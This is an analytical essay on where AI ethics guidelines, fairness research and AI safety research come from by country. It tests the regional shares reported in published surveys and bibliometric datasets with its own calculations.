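Corrêa and colleagues support this with a review of AI ethics in Africa by Kiemde and Kora, who discuss several African papers and reports and note that 17 of the African Union's 55 members have data protection and privacy laws. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Corrêa and colleagues add that they missed discussions in other media, including academic papers, because they focused on published guidelines.

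The argument makes it very likely that people in these places discuss AI ethics, but it does not show that they have published many guidelines, since a country can do a great deal of AI research and issue few principles. The surveys also leave academic papers and data protection laws out of the American and European totals, so adding them only for Africa or India would distort the comparison in a new way.

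### How large would the gap have to be?

One can at least work out how many documents the surveys would have to have missed. Let *N* be the number of documents in a survey and *W* the number from North America and Europe. If the survey missed *m* documents, all from elsewhere, the two regions' share falls to half when

$$\frac{W}{N+m} = \frac{1}{2}, \quad \text{so} \quad m = 2W - N$$

Half is an arbitrary line, but it is the point at which "most guidelines come from North America and Europe" stops being true.

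| | Documents (*N*) | From North America or Europe (*W*) | Missing documents needed (*m*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues, all documents | 84 | 56 | 28 |
| Jobin and colleagues, only those with a country or region | 65 | 56 | 47 |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | 132 | 64 |
| Igarapé Institute | 734 | 446 | 158 |

The figure for Corrêa and colleagues is a minimum, because their 132 documents leave out European countries outside Western Europe. For Jobin and colleagues, 28 is the more generous test, because it counts all the "international" and unlabelled documents as coming from other regions. Without those, the list has only nine documents from other regions. If another 47 existed, the search found nine out of 56, about one in six, but every document from Europe and North America.

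It missed some of those. For each Western document that a survey missed, one more is needed from elsewhere. Three of AlgorithmWatch's first six entries aren't on Jobin and colleagues' list, and they are British, American and French. Some of them may have failed the entry rules (the American one is about data ethics), but the missing documents are clearly not all non-Western.

Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, examined 112 documents from 25 countries, published between 2016 and mid-2019. Jobin and colleagues, who stopped a little earlier, covered 84 documents from 17 countries. Part of the difference comes from policy strategies, which Schiff and colleagues included, but the difference still suggests that a survey could miss a good number of documents.

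It is harder to say where the missing documents come from. Corrêa and colleagues list 116 more documents than Jobin and colleagues, and North America and Europe account for 76 of the increase, or 66%. If most of the missing documents came from other regions, the longer list should have lowered North America and Europe's share. This suggests that the missing documents don't come overwhelmingly from other regions, but the evidence isn't decisive. Neither team worked in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic or Hindi, so a longer search could miss the same kinds of documents and return the same regional mix.

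### Do that many exist?

China is the obvious place to look for guidelines the surveys miss. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists at least five non-mandatory documents on AI ethics from Chinese authorities, starting with a development plan in 2017. Only that plan predates the cut-off that Jobin and colleagues used. Companies and research bodies have published more, and *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (2020) surveys guidelines from both, alongside those of governments.

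Slides from a 2022 talk on responsible AI in China, hosted by TU Wien, show seven Chinese guidance documents, 17 from the EU and 18 from the United States. The United States still leads China, even in a count by someone looking specifically at China, but by much less than the 58 to 11 in the survey by Corrêa and colleagues.

A thorough search would have to start from Chinese sources. For example, *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) searches the central government's online policy library for Chinese terms such as those for "large model" and "generative artificial intelligence", and collects documents from the science ministry and the internet regulator separately. Neither Jobin and colleagues nor Corrêa and colleagues used a method like this. It would certainly find documents they missed, but many would be ordinary government policy that mentions AI, which these surveys would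 not have counted from the US government either.

Even many missing Chinese guidelines would not be enough. If Corrêa and colleagues found only one Chinese guideline in four, they missed 33, which is about half of the 64 needed, assuming they missed none from North America or Western Europe.

Language explains less of the shortage of guidelines from Latin America. Most of the team led by Corrêa worked at a Brazilian university, and they read Portuguese and Spanish, yet they found only seven Latin American documents. Their sample includes a declaration of ethical principles for AI in Latin America, published by the regional group IA LATAM. *Mapping Principles of Artificial Intelligence*, an undated study by the Brazilian web research centre Ceweb.br, looked for initiatives from several regions and found no document produced for Brazil. Since even a Brazilian centre found none for its own country,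 there were probably few early guidelines to find.

Tidjon and Khomh also searched outside the usual places. They inspected more than 350 reports and websites and chose 100 of them using three criteria, including diversity of countries and continents. In South America, they found that Colombia was the first to publish national principles, followed by Chile, and that Argentina and Brazil had none.

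The totals count mentions of principles such as fairness or privacy in each country's documents, not the documents themselves. The sample was chosen partly to represent every continent, but 375 of the 521 mentions (72%) came from North America and Europe, including Russia. Six came from South Africa, the only African country counted.

A survey's finding that a country has no national principles can be misleading on its own. Tidjon and Khomh report that Mexico had released none by 2022, but Ienca and Vayena had attributed a document to Mexico two years earlier. Both can be right, since not every document issued in a country sets out national principles.

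The surveys may also include regional documents without crediting the region. Latin American and Caribbean governments signed the Santiago Declaration on ethical AI in 2023. In 2024 the African Union adopted a continental AI strategy, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a guide to AI governance and ethics. All three came too late for every survey in the table except the Igarapé Institute's. A count by country would probably list them under "international", and a strategy for 55 African states would count as one document, the same as a company's list of principles.

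*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports a more careful search for recent years. It looked for rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. It covers twenty jurisdictions that matter in AI policy but have no developer of the most advanced models, which excludes the United States and China. Fourteen are outside Europe and North America, including Brazil, Chile, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

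They began with inventories from the OECD and UNESCO, then searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators. They used the same search terms everywhere, translated into the language of each source, and had outside experts check the results for each jurisdiction. For Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean, which nobody on the team read well enough, they relied partly on AI translation. They recorded an absence only after completing a search.

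This produced 101 instruments, and only 22% of the provisions in them are binding law. Thirteen of the fourteen jurisdictions outside Europe and North America had at least one relevant provision, counting bills that have not passed. The exception was South Africa, whose draft national AI policy was never adopted. Kenya had provisions in all four areas that Schwab and colleagues examined, from risk assessment to reporting serious incidents, but none were in binding law.

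The mapping can't be used to correct the regional shares, because it leaves out voluntary company commitments and two of the biggest sources of AI policy, and its sample was chosen partly for regional spread. Its subject also barely existed when Jobin and colleagues were searching. But the mapping does make it more plausible that surveys miss a large number of recent government documents, since a patient search of primary sources turned up relevant material in almost every place covered.

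For the Western majority to disappear, the Igarapé Institute would have to have missed 158 instruments by the end of 2024. Its list covers 78 countries and regional organisations, which leaves at least 117 countries with no entry. Those countries would need to average more than one missed instrument each to reach 158, although missing documents from countries already on the list, such as Kenya or Indonesia, could make up part of the number. The list probably misses Western documents too, because its main source excludes companies and civil society groups, which publish mostly in Europe and North America. The Western majority therefore looks secure for guidelines published up to 2019. It is less secure for government documents of the mid-2020s, because no search for them has yet been both worldwide and thorough.

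### Norms that are not lists of principles

India's only entry on Jobin and colleagues' list is part of a national strategy. They considered only its section on ethics, privacy and security, and found it through one of their link collections. One of these collections was a page about national AI strategies. They did look inside longer documents, but it is hard to know which ones to open, because a strategy with "growth" or "innovation" in its title may never come up in a search for "ethical AI".

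Other rules are further from the usual format. Schwab and colleagues include a resolution of Brazil's National Council of Justice that requires audits of the impact assessments for AI used in courts. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells financial firms to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. Japan sets testing requirements for generative AI in its purchasing rules, which bind only companies that sell to the government. All of these state what responsible use of AI requires, but someone looking for a page headed "our principles" would miss them.

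China often publishes AI ethics guidance in types of official document that guideline surveys exclude or overlook. In May 2026 its national committee for cybersecurity standards issued *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0*, which the World Internet Conference (2026) describes as a principle-based reference document drafted by universities, institutes and companies. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists nine principles in what appears to be the same text. A survey that excludes official standards might still leave the guidelines out because a standards committee issued them. The OECD lists China's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Ethical Governance of Science and Technology* among AI policies, even though the title doesn't mention AI.

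Some proposals never become separate publications. According to Nesta, a British innovation foundation, the chief executives of Baidu and Tencent submitted calls for AI ethics rules to the Two Sessions of March 2019, the yearly meetings of China's legislature and its main advisory body. An American company would more likely post such a proposal on its website, where a Google search would find it.

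Written texts can also be a poor record of what people are expected to do. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The expert gave the example of guidance on screening telecommunications suppliers, which did not name the supplier the ministry meant, though everyone knew which one it was. When a community decides how to use a technology by talking it over, there may be no document to collect. A survey of documents cannot estimate how common this is in rich or poor countries.

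Counting more types of document does not necessarily raise the share of regions that the surveys underrepresent, because Europe and the United States also produce strategies, laws and standards. The slides hosted by TU Wien give 15 regulations for China and 27 each for the EU and the United States. North America and Europe still have a majority in the Igarapé Institute's broader count.

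## Where is research on AI ethics and fairness written?

Research papers are easier to collect than guidelines. The most detailed recent count for fairness comes from Shrestha and colleagues, most of whom work at a research centre in Nepal. They collected 692 papers on AI bias by searching the digital libraries of two large computing societies (IEEE Xplore and the ACM Digital Library), three broader databases (Scopus, ScienceDirect and Engineering Village) and the proceedings of the FAccT conference. Apart from one influential paper from 2012, all the papers date from 2015 or later, and 70% of the collection dates from 2023 or later.

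The United States has the most papers by first author, with 337 (48.7%), ahead of China and the UK. These three countries and Germany, which has 39, account for more than two thirds of the collection. India has 20, the most of any country in South Asia, Africa or Latin America.

The search used English terms and databases that favour English-language publications from the Global North. Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this bias from a real difference in output, but they doubt that broader coverage would reverse the pattern. They seem right about the overall ranking, since China would need another 286 first-authored papers to match the United States, more than five times as many as the search found from China. The American share is less certain, because a hundred missing papers from other countries would lower it to 43%.

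### Which kinds of fairness research are mostly American?

Shrestha and colleagues sorted the papers by hand into five areas. The largest, general fairness, has 319 papers on definitions and methods that aren't tied to one use, such as a rule that a program should make mistakes equally often for men and women. Another 151 papers are about language models and other language processing, and 115 are about health. The other two areas are recommender systems, which choose what to show people online (69), and methods for data about connections between people or things (38).

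| | Papers | US first author | Chinese first author |
|---|---|---|---|
| General fairness | 319 | 58.3% | 1.3% |
| Health | 115 | 45.2% | 4.3% |
| The other three areas together | 258 | 38% | 16% |

The American share is highest in general fairness, where Chinese first authors wrote only four papers. They wrote 26 papers on language and 12 on recommender systems, about 17% of the papers on each topic. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that Chinese researchers concentrate on systems people already use and do less work on the theory of fairness.

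The first-author figures are safer to quote for individual areas. For general fairness, Shrestha and colleagues also give an all-author American share of 55.4%, which is lower than the first-author share. Both figures can't be shares of the 319 papers, because every paper with an American first author has at least one American author. The 55.4% is probably a share of all the credits countries received under whole counting.

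### Do other areas inherit American definitions?

Shrestha and colleagues argue that American dominance of general fairness research affects the whole field, because other areas borrow its definitions and benchmarks. Suppose researchers in California define fairness as equal error rates across American racial categories. A hospital in Nepal that adopted this definition might never check whether its software works equally well for patients of different castes.

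They measured how far American authors dominate general fairness research, but they only inferred the borrowing from the area's size, its citations and the wording of its abstracts, none of which is strong evidence.

Citations are more relevant than an area's size, because an area can be large without anyone outside it using its results. General fairness has the highest median, at 13 citations per paper. Shrestha and colleagues report that its lead is significant over three of the other areas but not over health, which has a median of 10.

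Shrestha and colleagues also compared each area's total citations with its citations from other papers in the collection. General fairness has 28 total citations for every one from inside the collection, while health has 77. The researchers take the low ratio for general fairness as a sign that the field relies on it for its foundations. But nearly half of the collection is about general fairness, so many of the inside citations may come from the same area. Recommender systems have an even lower ratio, 23, but the researchers interpret that one as a sign that the research is self-contained.

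One study used software to group abstracts with similar wording. It found four groups and presents the fact that general fairness papers appeared in all of them as evidence that their vocabulary is used across the field. However, 81% of those papers were in a single group. A repeat of the analysis with the software's default settings found three groups, with 90% of the general fairness papers in one. Similar wording also can't show who borrowed from whom.

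Stronger evidence would come from reading the 115 health papers and recording where each one got its definition of fairness and its test data. Some borrowing is very likely, since researchers rarely invent a new definition for every application, but these data don't show how much. Shrestha and colleagues also cite a team member's finding that language models show bias in Nepal in forms that existing tests don't fully capture. This is evidence that tests developed elsewhere can fit a country badly, but it doesn't show that the concentration of authors caused the problem.

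### How concentrated is a Gini of 0.78?

The Gini coefficient of 0.78 covers only the 52 countries that contributed to the collection, so adding the absent ones as zeros raises it. A country with no papers leaves the total unchanged but differs from every other country by that country's full count. If *n* countries have a coefficient of *G*, and adding countries without papers brings the number to *N*, the new coefficient is

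$$G_N = 1 - \frac{n}{N}(1 - G)$$

For the 193 members of the United Nations, this gives 1 − (52/193)(1 − 0.7842), or about 0.94. The lower figure, 0.7842, measures how evenly the participating countries share the work, while the higher one also counts the countries that don't participate.

The United States accounts for much, but not all, of the 0.78 coefficient. If the other 51 countries had equal numbers of papers, the American lead alone would produce a coefficient of about 0.47. Without the United States, the coefficient for the other 51 is still about 0.63, because China, the UK and Germany have far more papers than most of the others.

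The same adjustment reverses a finding about institutions. Shrestha and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.59 for the 703 institutions with any author and 0.39 for the 369 with a first author. They conclude that more institutions share in leading papers than the overall figures suggest. But the second coefficient leaves out the 334 institutions that never led a paper. Including them as zeros raises it to 0.68, which means leadership is more concentrated than participation.

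Universities seem to lead research papers more often than companies do. Among the twenty most productive institutions in general fairness research, Google has 18.6% of the contributions when all authors are counted, but 9.6% when only first authors are. Carnegie Mellon University has the largest first-author share, at 15.8%.

### Are the biggest producers cited most?

Countries that published more papers did not consistently have higher median citations. China and India are both among the ten largest producers but have the two lowest medians, while Austria and Spain have higher medians than the United States.

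Shrestha and colleagues say this confirms that volume and impact are separate, but eleven countries are too few to confirm it. With a sample that small, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.6 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate relationship. They do warn that the medians for smaller producers are unstable.

Medians also don't reflect the most-cited papers. Half of the papers in the collection have nine citations or fewer, but the mean is 93.5. Three papers account for more than a fifth of all citations: a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of racial bias in an American health-care algorithm, a critique of large language models by Bender and colleagues, and a 2012 paper by Dwork and colleagues that proposed a definition of fairness. All three had first authors working in the United States, even though the American median is modest.

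### Health and trust

Most counts record only where authors work. In *A scientometric analysis of fairness in health AI literature*, Alberto, Alberto and colleagues (2024) also tried to find out where authors came from. They searched PubMed, Embase and Google Scholar in December 2022 and kept 375 papers by 1,984 authors. They found that 82.2% of all authors were originally from high-income countries, and that 92.5% of first authors worked in high-income countries.

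The United States was the country of origin of 175 first authors (47%) and the workplace of 220 (59%), so at least 45 of those working there came from another country. The real number is probably higher. When authors didn't disclose a home country, Alberto and colleagues used the location of the earliest education they could trace, so someone who moved to the United States for university could be counted as American.

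Only one first author worked in a low-income country, Mozambique, and no last author did. In medicine, the last author is usually the senior researcher who supervised the project.

Alberto and colleagues also report that papers from richer countries received more citations. This finding rests on simple totals, which are weak evidence when 94% of last authors work in high-income countries. Their regressions tested the authors' gender and race, and neither had a significant effect on citations.

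Alberto and colleagues found that 59% of first authors were American, well above the 45% that Shrestha and colleagues found for health. Researchers outside the United States may have taken up the subject since 2022. But Alberto and colleagues also relied more on medical databases and included opinion pieces, so the two figures can't establish a trend.

Recommendations about AI and health equity come even more heavily from the United States. *Recommended guidelines concerning artificial intelligence and health equity* reviews 166 publications, of which 116 (70%) have a first author in the United States, ten in the UK and two in China. Sixteen of the publications are specifically about the United States, while 139 are for a general or global audience, and at least 89 of those 139 must have a first author in the United States. A broader review of ethical principles in medical AI, *Responsible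 artificial intelligence in healthcare*, found that 83% of studies came from high-income countries.

Research on whether people trust AI has a longer history and a similar geographic distribution. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 1,156 English-language studies published from 2000 to 2023 and assigned each study to its corresponding author's country. The United States, Germany and the UK produced about 56% of the studies, and Global North countries that Benk and colleagues class as WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) produced 80.5%.

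Benk and colleagues also traced the 36,306 works these studies cite. The three leading countries account for about 46% of those works, so trust researchers cite work from a somewhat wider range of countries than they work in. Most of the difference comes from Germany. The American share is nearly the same, at 34% of the studies and 31% of the works they cite.

### Ethics beyond fairness

China ranks much higher when a count covers more than fairness. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI*, collected 17,799 English-language papers from AI journals and conferences since 2015. Each paper's title or keywords contained at least one of 14 terms, including "fair", "bias", "safety", "privacy" and "security". China and the United States together contributed over 40% of the papers, and five of the ten most productive institutions were Chinese.

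Most of these papers are about privacy and security, such as ways to protect data on a network. Some may have little to do with ethics, since "discriminate", like "bias", also has a technical meaning.

Zhang and colleagues then looked separately at 380 papers that use the phrase "responsible AI" or "responsible artificial intelligence". The United States produced the most of these papers, followed by the UK, Australia and the Netherlands, and none of the 16 most productive institutions is Chinese. Zhang and colleagues see this as evidence that Western universities are shaping the field's concepts.

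A simpler explanation is that the smaller search selected people who use a particular English phrase. It would miss a Chinese team that works on the same problems but calls them privacy or trustworthy AI, though the larger search would include that team. The smaller search also covered all disciplines, including law and the social sciences, while the larger one covered only computer science. The contrast could come from the phrase, the disciplines or both.

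Country rankings can also look different in small samples. *Towards a Privacy and Security-Aware Framework for Ethical AI* (2024) lists Australia and Germany with 10.38% each of the AI ethics papers published from 2020 to 2023. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 106 papers, eleven from each country. With so few papers, one active research group could put a country near the top of the ranking.

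China appears to have overtaken the United States in papers on responsible AI in 2025. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of data on AI from Stanford University's HAI institute, counts these papers at six leading conferences. In 2024 the United States had 788 and China had 322. In 2025 China had 812 and the United States had 394. The United States still has the most papers in total for 2019 to 2025.

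Stanford HAI considers the reversal consistent with China's general lead in AI research. But China built that lead over many years, so that lead doesn't explain why the American count halved in one year while the total number of papers grew by 19%. A change in the data or in how papers are assigned to countries could explain part of the drop. Another year of figures should help settle this.

These conference figures also cover more than ethics in the usual sense. Security and safety is the largest topic, with 641 papers in 2025, compared with 462 on fairness and bias. The keywords used to identify papers match only 67% of FAccT papers, even though the whole conference is on the subject. A count based on them probably misses much of the work by lawyers, philosophers and social scientists, who are less likely to use the standard technical terms.

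### What should these shares be compared with?

The United States' 48.7% share may seem surprisingly high, given that China has been well ahead in AI research in general for several years.

*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) tracks each country's share of AI papers using fractional counting. In 2000, the United States and the 27 countries now in the EU together accounted for 57% of papers, and China for 5%. By 2025, the US and EU shares had fallen to about 12% each, while China's had risen to 36%. The 2025 data are provisional.

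Stanford HAI gives much lower figures for 2024: 17.8% for China, 11.1% for Europe, 7.6% for India and 7.3% for the United States. They are lower mainly because 39.3% of its total has no known country. Excluding that share raises China to 29% and the United States to 12%, close to Hung's results.

| | First-authored papers on AI bias (Shrestha and colleagues) | All AI papers, 2020 (Hung) | All AI papers, 2025 (Hung) |
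|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 48.7% | 18.5% | 12.0% |
| China | 7.4% | 20.6% | 35.9% |
| UK | 6.8% | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| Germany | 5.6% | 4.3% | 2.8% |
| India | 2.9% | 8.4% | 9.8% |

By this comparison, the United States produces between two and a half and four times its expected share of bias research. China produces between a fifth and a little over a third of its expected share, and India about a third. A lack of AI researchers in China and India therefore doesn't explain the shortage of papers from those countries.

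The comparison is somewhat unfair because Hung's data come from OpenAlex, a very broad open catalogue that includes many minor journals, while Shrestha and colleagues used more selective databases and also followed citations. Highly cited AI papers may be a closer match to their sample.

The American share is much higher among highly cited AI papers. ETO's *The state of global AI research* covers 2017 to 2022 and looks at the most cited tenth of each year's articles. American authors contributed to 36% of those articles and Chinese authors to 31%, although China had more articles overall. In *A Bibliometric Analysis of Highly Cited Artificial Intelligence Publications* (2024), which counts citations up to 2022, 35% of the papers have a first author from the United States and 12% have one from China.

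China has since gained ground in high-impact papers too. Hung puts its share at about 48% in 2025, against 13% to 14% each for the United States and the EU, though papers from 2025 have had little time to collect citations. In Stanford HAI's count of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2024, the United States still leads China slightly, by 46 to 41, compared with 64 to 33 in 2021.

The choice of baseline matters more for the American result than for the Chinese one. The American share of bias research is only about a third higher than the American share of ETO's highly cited papers. China's share of bias research is low against every baseline, including the one in which it has 12% of the highly cited papers.

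Population is a better baseline for judging whether the people AI affects take part in the research. Counting by first author, the United States' share of papers is about twelve times its share of the world's population. India has more than a sixth of the world's people, but its share of papers is about a sixth of its population share. We can't infer the cause of this gap from the ratios, because they reflect both a country's general research capacity and its researchers' interest in fairness.

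AI research is also an incomplete baseline because many researchers in AI ethics and fairness come from law, philosophy and the social sciences. American and British universities are prominent in the English-language literature of those disciplines, so including them in the baseline would probably make the American and British shares look less unusual. The best test for the technical part of the field would compare fairness papers with all other papers at the same conferences, using the same counting rule for both.

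## Where is alignment and safety research written?

In the largest count of AI safety research, from ETO, the United States ranks first and China second, but the American lead has shrunk quickly. That count covers far more than alignment, and there seems to be no good count by country for alignment alone.

### What ETO counts as safety research

ETO defines safety research broadly, including bias, explainability, testing and robustness as well as alignment. Robustness means keeping a system reliable when its inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or deliberately misleading. A paper on why a self-driving car misreads a damaged road sign and a paper on bias in credit scoring would both count.

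The definition leaves out arguments about what fairness or ethics should mean. An article arguing that developers should favour utilitarian ethics probably wouldn't count, but one on how to make a system follow utilitarian values probably would. ETO also normally excludes research agendas, most policy papers and most work on privacy-preserving machine learning.

Excluding research agendas matters for alignment because some of its best-known texts are agendas. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) credit the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with defining the field's technical agenda around five problems. On a strict reading of the definition, that paper wouldn't count as safety research.

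To apply the definition to a whole database, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each one as safety research or not. They then wrote 83 simple rules, most of which match keywords, places of publication or dates, and used them to roughly label a larger set with 15,000 more articles. A classifier trained on these rough labels sorts the rest of the database.

Measured against the human labels, the classifier's precision was 73.1%, so about 27 of every 100 articles it picked weren't safety research. Its recall was 79.8%, so it missed about one safety article in five. These errors partly cancel in the total. For every 100 articles the classifier picks, there are about 92 safety articles, of which it picks 73 and misses 19.

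Comparisons between countries depend more on whether the errors are equally common in each country. If precision were 80% for American articles and 65% for Chinese ones, the true ratio of American to Chinese articles would be about 2.15, rather than the 1.75 in the current figures.

The count covers only articles with an English title or abstract. A paper written in Chinese counts if it has an English abstract, as many do, and is in the database. ETO says Chinese policies have made Chinese-language publication data hard to obtain, and it warns against drawing firm conclusions about China's total output.

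### The figures for 2019 to 2024

The table shows the seven countries with the most articles in ETO's current figures, which use whole counting. The most-cited tenth is the 10% of each year's articles that have the most citations. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the percentage of each country's articles that are in that tenth.

| | Articles | Share of all | Growth, 2019–2024 | Articles in the most-cited tenth | Share of that tenth | Own articles that reached it |
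|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 1,643 | 30% | 14% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 916 | 16% | 14% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 264 | 5% | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 313 | 6% | 13% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 100 | 2% | 4% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 209 | 4% | 14% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 177% | 230 | 4% | 19% |

The United States has nearly twice as many highly cited articles as China, but only because it has nearly twice as many articles overall. American and Chinese articles were about equally likely to rank in the top tenth by citations. American articles average more citations, 48 against 36. Part of that gap is probably because American output has grown slowly, so more of it dates from the earlier years and has had longer to be cited.

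India's output grew almost sixteenfold from a very small base. Assuming each country's output grew at a steady rate, India published roughly 1,000 safety articles in 2024, while Germany and the UK published about 600 each. Few Indian articles are highly cited, even compared with other articles from the same year.

Carnegie Mellon University has the most articles of any organisation (646), followed by Tsinghua University in Beijing (588) and the Chinese Academy of Sciences (494). The list of companies suggests that these counts are an unreliable guide to where alignment research is done. Bosch, the German engineering firm, is in the top ten with 93 articles. OpenAI and Anthropic are not, so each has at most 76, the count for tenth-placed Baidu. Both do a great deal of alignment research, but much of it is either never published as scholarly articles or published in a small number of long papers.

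### Why did the American share fall by half?

The United States had 40% of the articles in the first release of these data, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, and 30% in the second, *Still a drop in the bucket*. It now has 21%. China had 12% each time. In the first two rows of the table below, the American and Chinese counts are the published shares multiplied by the published totals. In the last row, the total is the American count divided by the American share.

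| Years covered | All articles | US share | Chinese share | US articles | Chinese articles | US articles per Chinese article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | about 12,000 | about 3,600 | 3.3 |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | about 13,500 | about 5,400 | 2.5 |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 11,829 | 6,772 | 1.75 |

The two drops seem to have different causes. In the first, the American count rose by about 1,500, but the total rose by 15,000. In the second, the American count fell.

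In the 2018–2023 figures, American, Chinese and European articles add up to 60% of the total. Their true combined share is at most that, because an article with authors in two of these places counts twice. At least 18,000 articles therefore had no recorded author in any of the three, up from a minimum of 8,700 in 2017–2022. Some of the extra articles came from other countries, such as India. Others had no known country, but ETO still includes them in the total.

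The documentation doesn't give the number of safety articles with no recorded country, but it must be large. The ten leading countries have 31,796 credits between them in the current figures, so at least 24,000 of the roughly 56,000 articles have no recorded author in any of the ten. Japan is tenth with 931 credits, and it would take about 26 more countries as productive as Japan to supply 24,000 articles. That isn't plausible when every other country has fewer, so many of these articles must have no recorded country. If such articles made up 30% of the total, the American share of articles with a known country would be 30%, and the Chinese share 17%.

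Missing addresses can't be the whole explanation, though. If they affected all countries equally, they would lower every country's share in the same proportion, so a fall from 40% to 30% for the United States would have taken China from 12% to 9%. China stayed at 12%, so its count must have grown faster than the American one.

This is why the last column of the table is more informative than the shares. With *N* articles in total, the ratio of the two shares is

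$$\frac{n_{\text{US}}/N}{n_{\text{China}}/N} = \frac{n_{\text{US}}}{n_{\text{China}}}$$

The ratio doesn't depend on the total, so articles that belong to no country don't affect it. It fell from 3.3 to 2.5 and then to 1.75. Rounding in the published shares can't explain the fall, because the first figure must lie between about 3.2 and 3.5 and the second between about 2.4 and 2.7.

The ratio only removes errors that affect both countries alike, so it doesn't help if the database lacks Chinese journals in particular, or if the software wrongly assigned foreign articles to the United States. Something like that misassignment may explain the second drop. The American count fell from about 13,500 to 11,829 when the period moved forward a year, dropping 2018 and adding 2024. American researchers published more on safety in 2024 than in 2018, so the count should have risen, and the database must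 have changed.

*Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* reports that ETO stopped using Web of Science in October 2025, which removed about 7% of its publications. The loss was fairly uniform across regions, so it should have had little effect on shares, and 7% of 13,500 articles is less than 1,000. The more important change was new software for matching authors to organisations and countries. It added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and corrected others, and some counts went down as a result, according to the announcement.

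The announcement doesn't break down the corrections by country, but a rough estimate is possible. If American output grew at a steady rate to reach the reported 66% increase, it was about 1,400 articles in 2018 and 2,500 in 2024. Replacing the 2024 figure with the 2018 one gives the United States about 10,700 articles for 2018–2023 in the new data, compared with 13,500 in the old. The same calculation for China gives about 5,000, compared with 5,400. The revision therefore seems to have removed about a fifth of the American articles and less than a tenth of the Chinese ones.

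For the same years, the ratio is about 2.15 in the new data and 2.5 in the old. Moving the period forward accounts for the rest of the decline, from 2.15 to 1.75. By this estimate, nearly half of the latest fall is an artefact of the revision and the rest is real. Output probably didn't grow smoothly, so the article counts behind this estimate could easily be off by several hundred.

The rankings of organisations also changed more between releases than changes in actual research could explain. Google had the most articles in the second release but isn't in the top six in the current one, even though each release covers six years and five of those years overlap. ETO warns that it doesn't group a company's divisions under the parent company, so a large firm's papers may be split among several names.

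The best evidence that the American lead is shrinking comes from the current release, where the same software processed every year's data. Between 2019 and 2024, American output grew by 66% and Chinese output by 365%, so the ratio of American to Chinese articles was 2.8 times as high in 2019 as in 2024. Assuming steady growth, there were about 3.3 American articles for every Chinese one in 2019 and about 1.2 in 2024. The last two years of data may be incomplete, which would distort the comparison if one country's records arrive later than the other's.

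The missing Chinese journals could hide a Chinese lead. Over the whole period, China would need another 5,057 articles to draw level, or about three missing articles for every four Chinese articles in the database. That would be a very large gap in coverage, though not an impossible one. For 2024 alone, the estimated difference is fewer than 400 articles, and 18% more Chinese articles would close it, so these data can't show which country published more safety research that year.

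### Alignment in the narrow sense

These counts are a poor measure of alignment research alone. The prominent groups of related papers in ETO's first release covered topics such as data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning and gender bias. A country could have a high count because of its work on explainable medical imaging, even if nobody there works on alignment.

Some recent studies of conference papers use a narrower definition. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. They counted a paper as safety research if it was about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They found 2,182 such papers from 2020 to 2025. The share of all papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 (roughly 35 papers) to 6.4% in 2025 (roughly 1,300).

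Roytburg and Miller filtered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, first with keywords and then with a language model, and found 2,874 purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 on both. The safety papers, counted with or without those on both subjects, come to about 4–5% of ETO's total for 2019–2024. The difference is partly because Roytburg and Miller covered only twelve conferences, and partly because the two counts define safety differently.

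Neither study reports which countries the papers come from. Silva and Oduro classify papers by topic, method and conference, and Roytburg and Miller study who writes with whom. Adding authors' affiliations to either list would probably be the quickest way to get a decent count of narrow safety research by country, but that count would still cover only conference papers. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, partly because they haven't been peer reviewed and partly because many later appear at a conference and would be counted twice.

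In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues review literature that is closer to alignment itself. They searched Scopus for computer science papers published up to November 2023 and found 734. They kept those that tried to define value alignment and discussed what makes it difficult, then followed references to find more, which gave them a final set of 172 papers.

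The team also dropped 13 papers that weren't available in English, a small number compared with the 172. These papers turned up even though the team was looking only for English-language papers and used an index and search terms that favour English. The count therefore doesn't show how much alignment research exists in other languages.

McKinlay and colleagues call their own perspective dominantly Western because the papers they reviewed neglected non-Western ethical systems and the team reading them was Western. Those are judgements about content and interpretation. The review doesn't count the papers by country, so we can't use it to work out what share came from the West.

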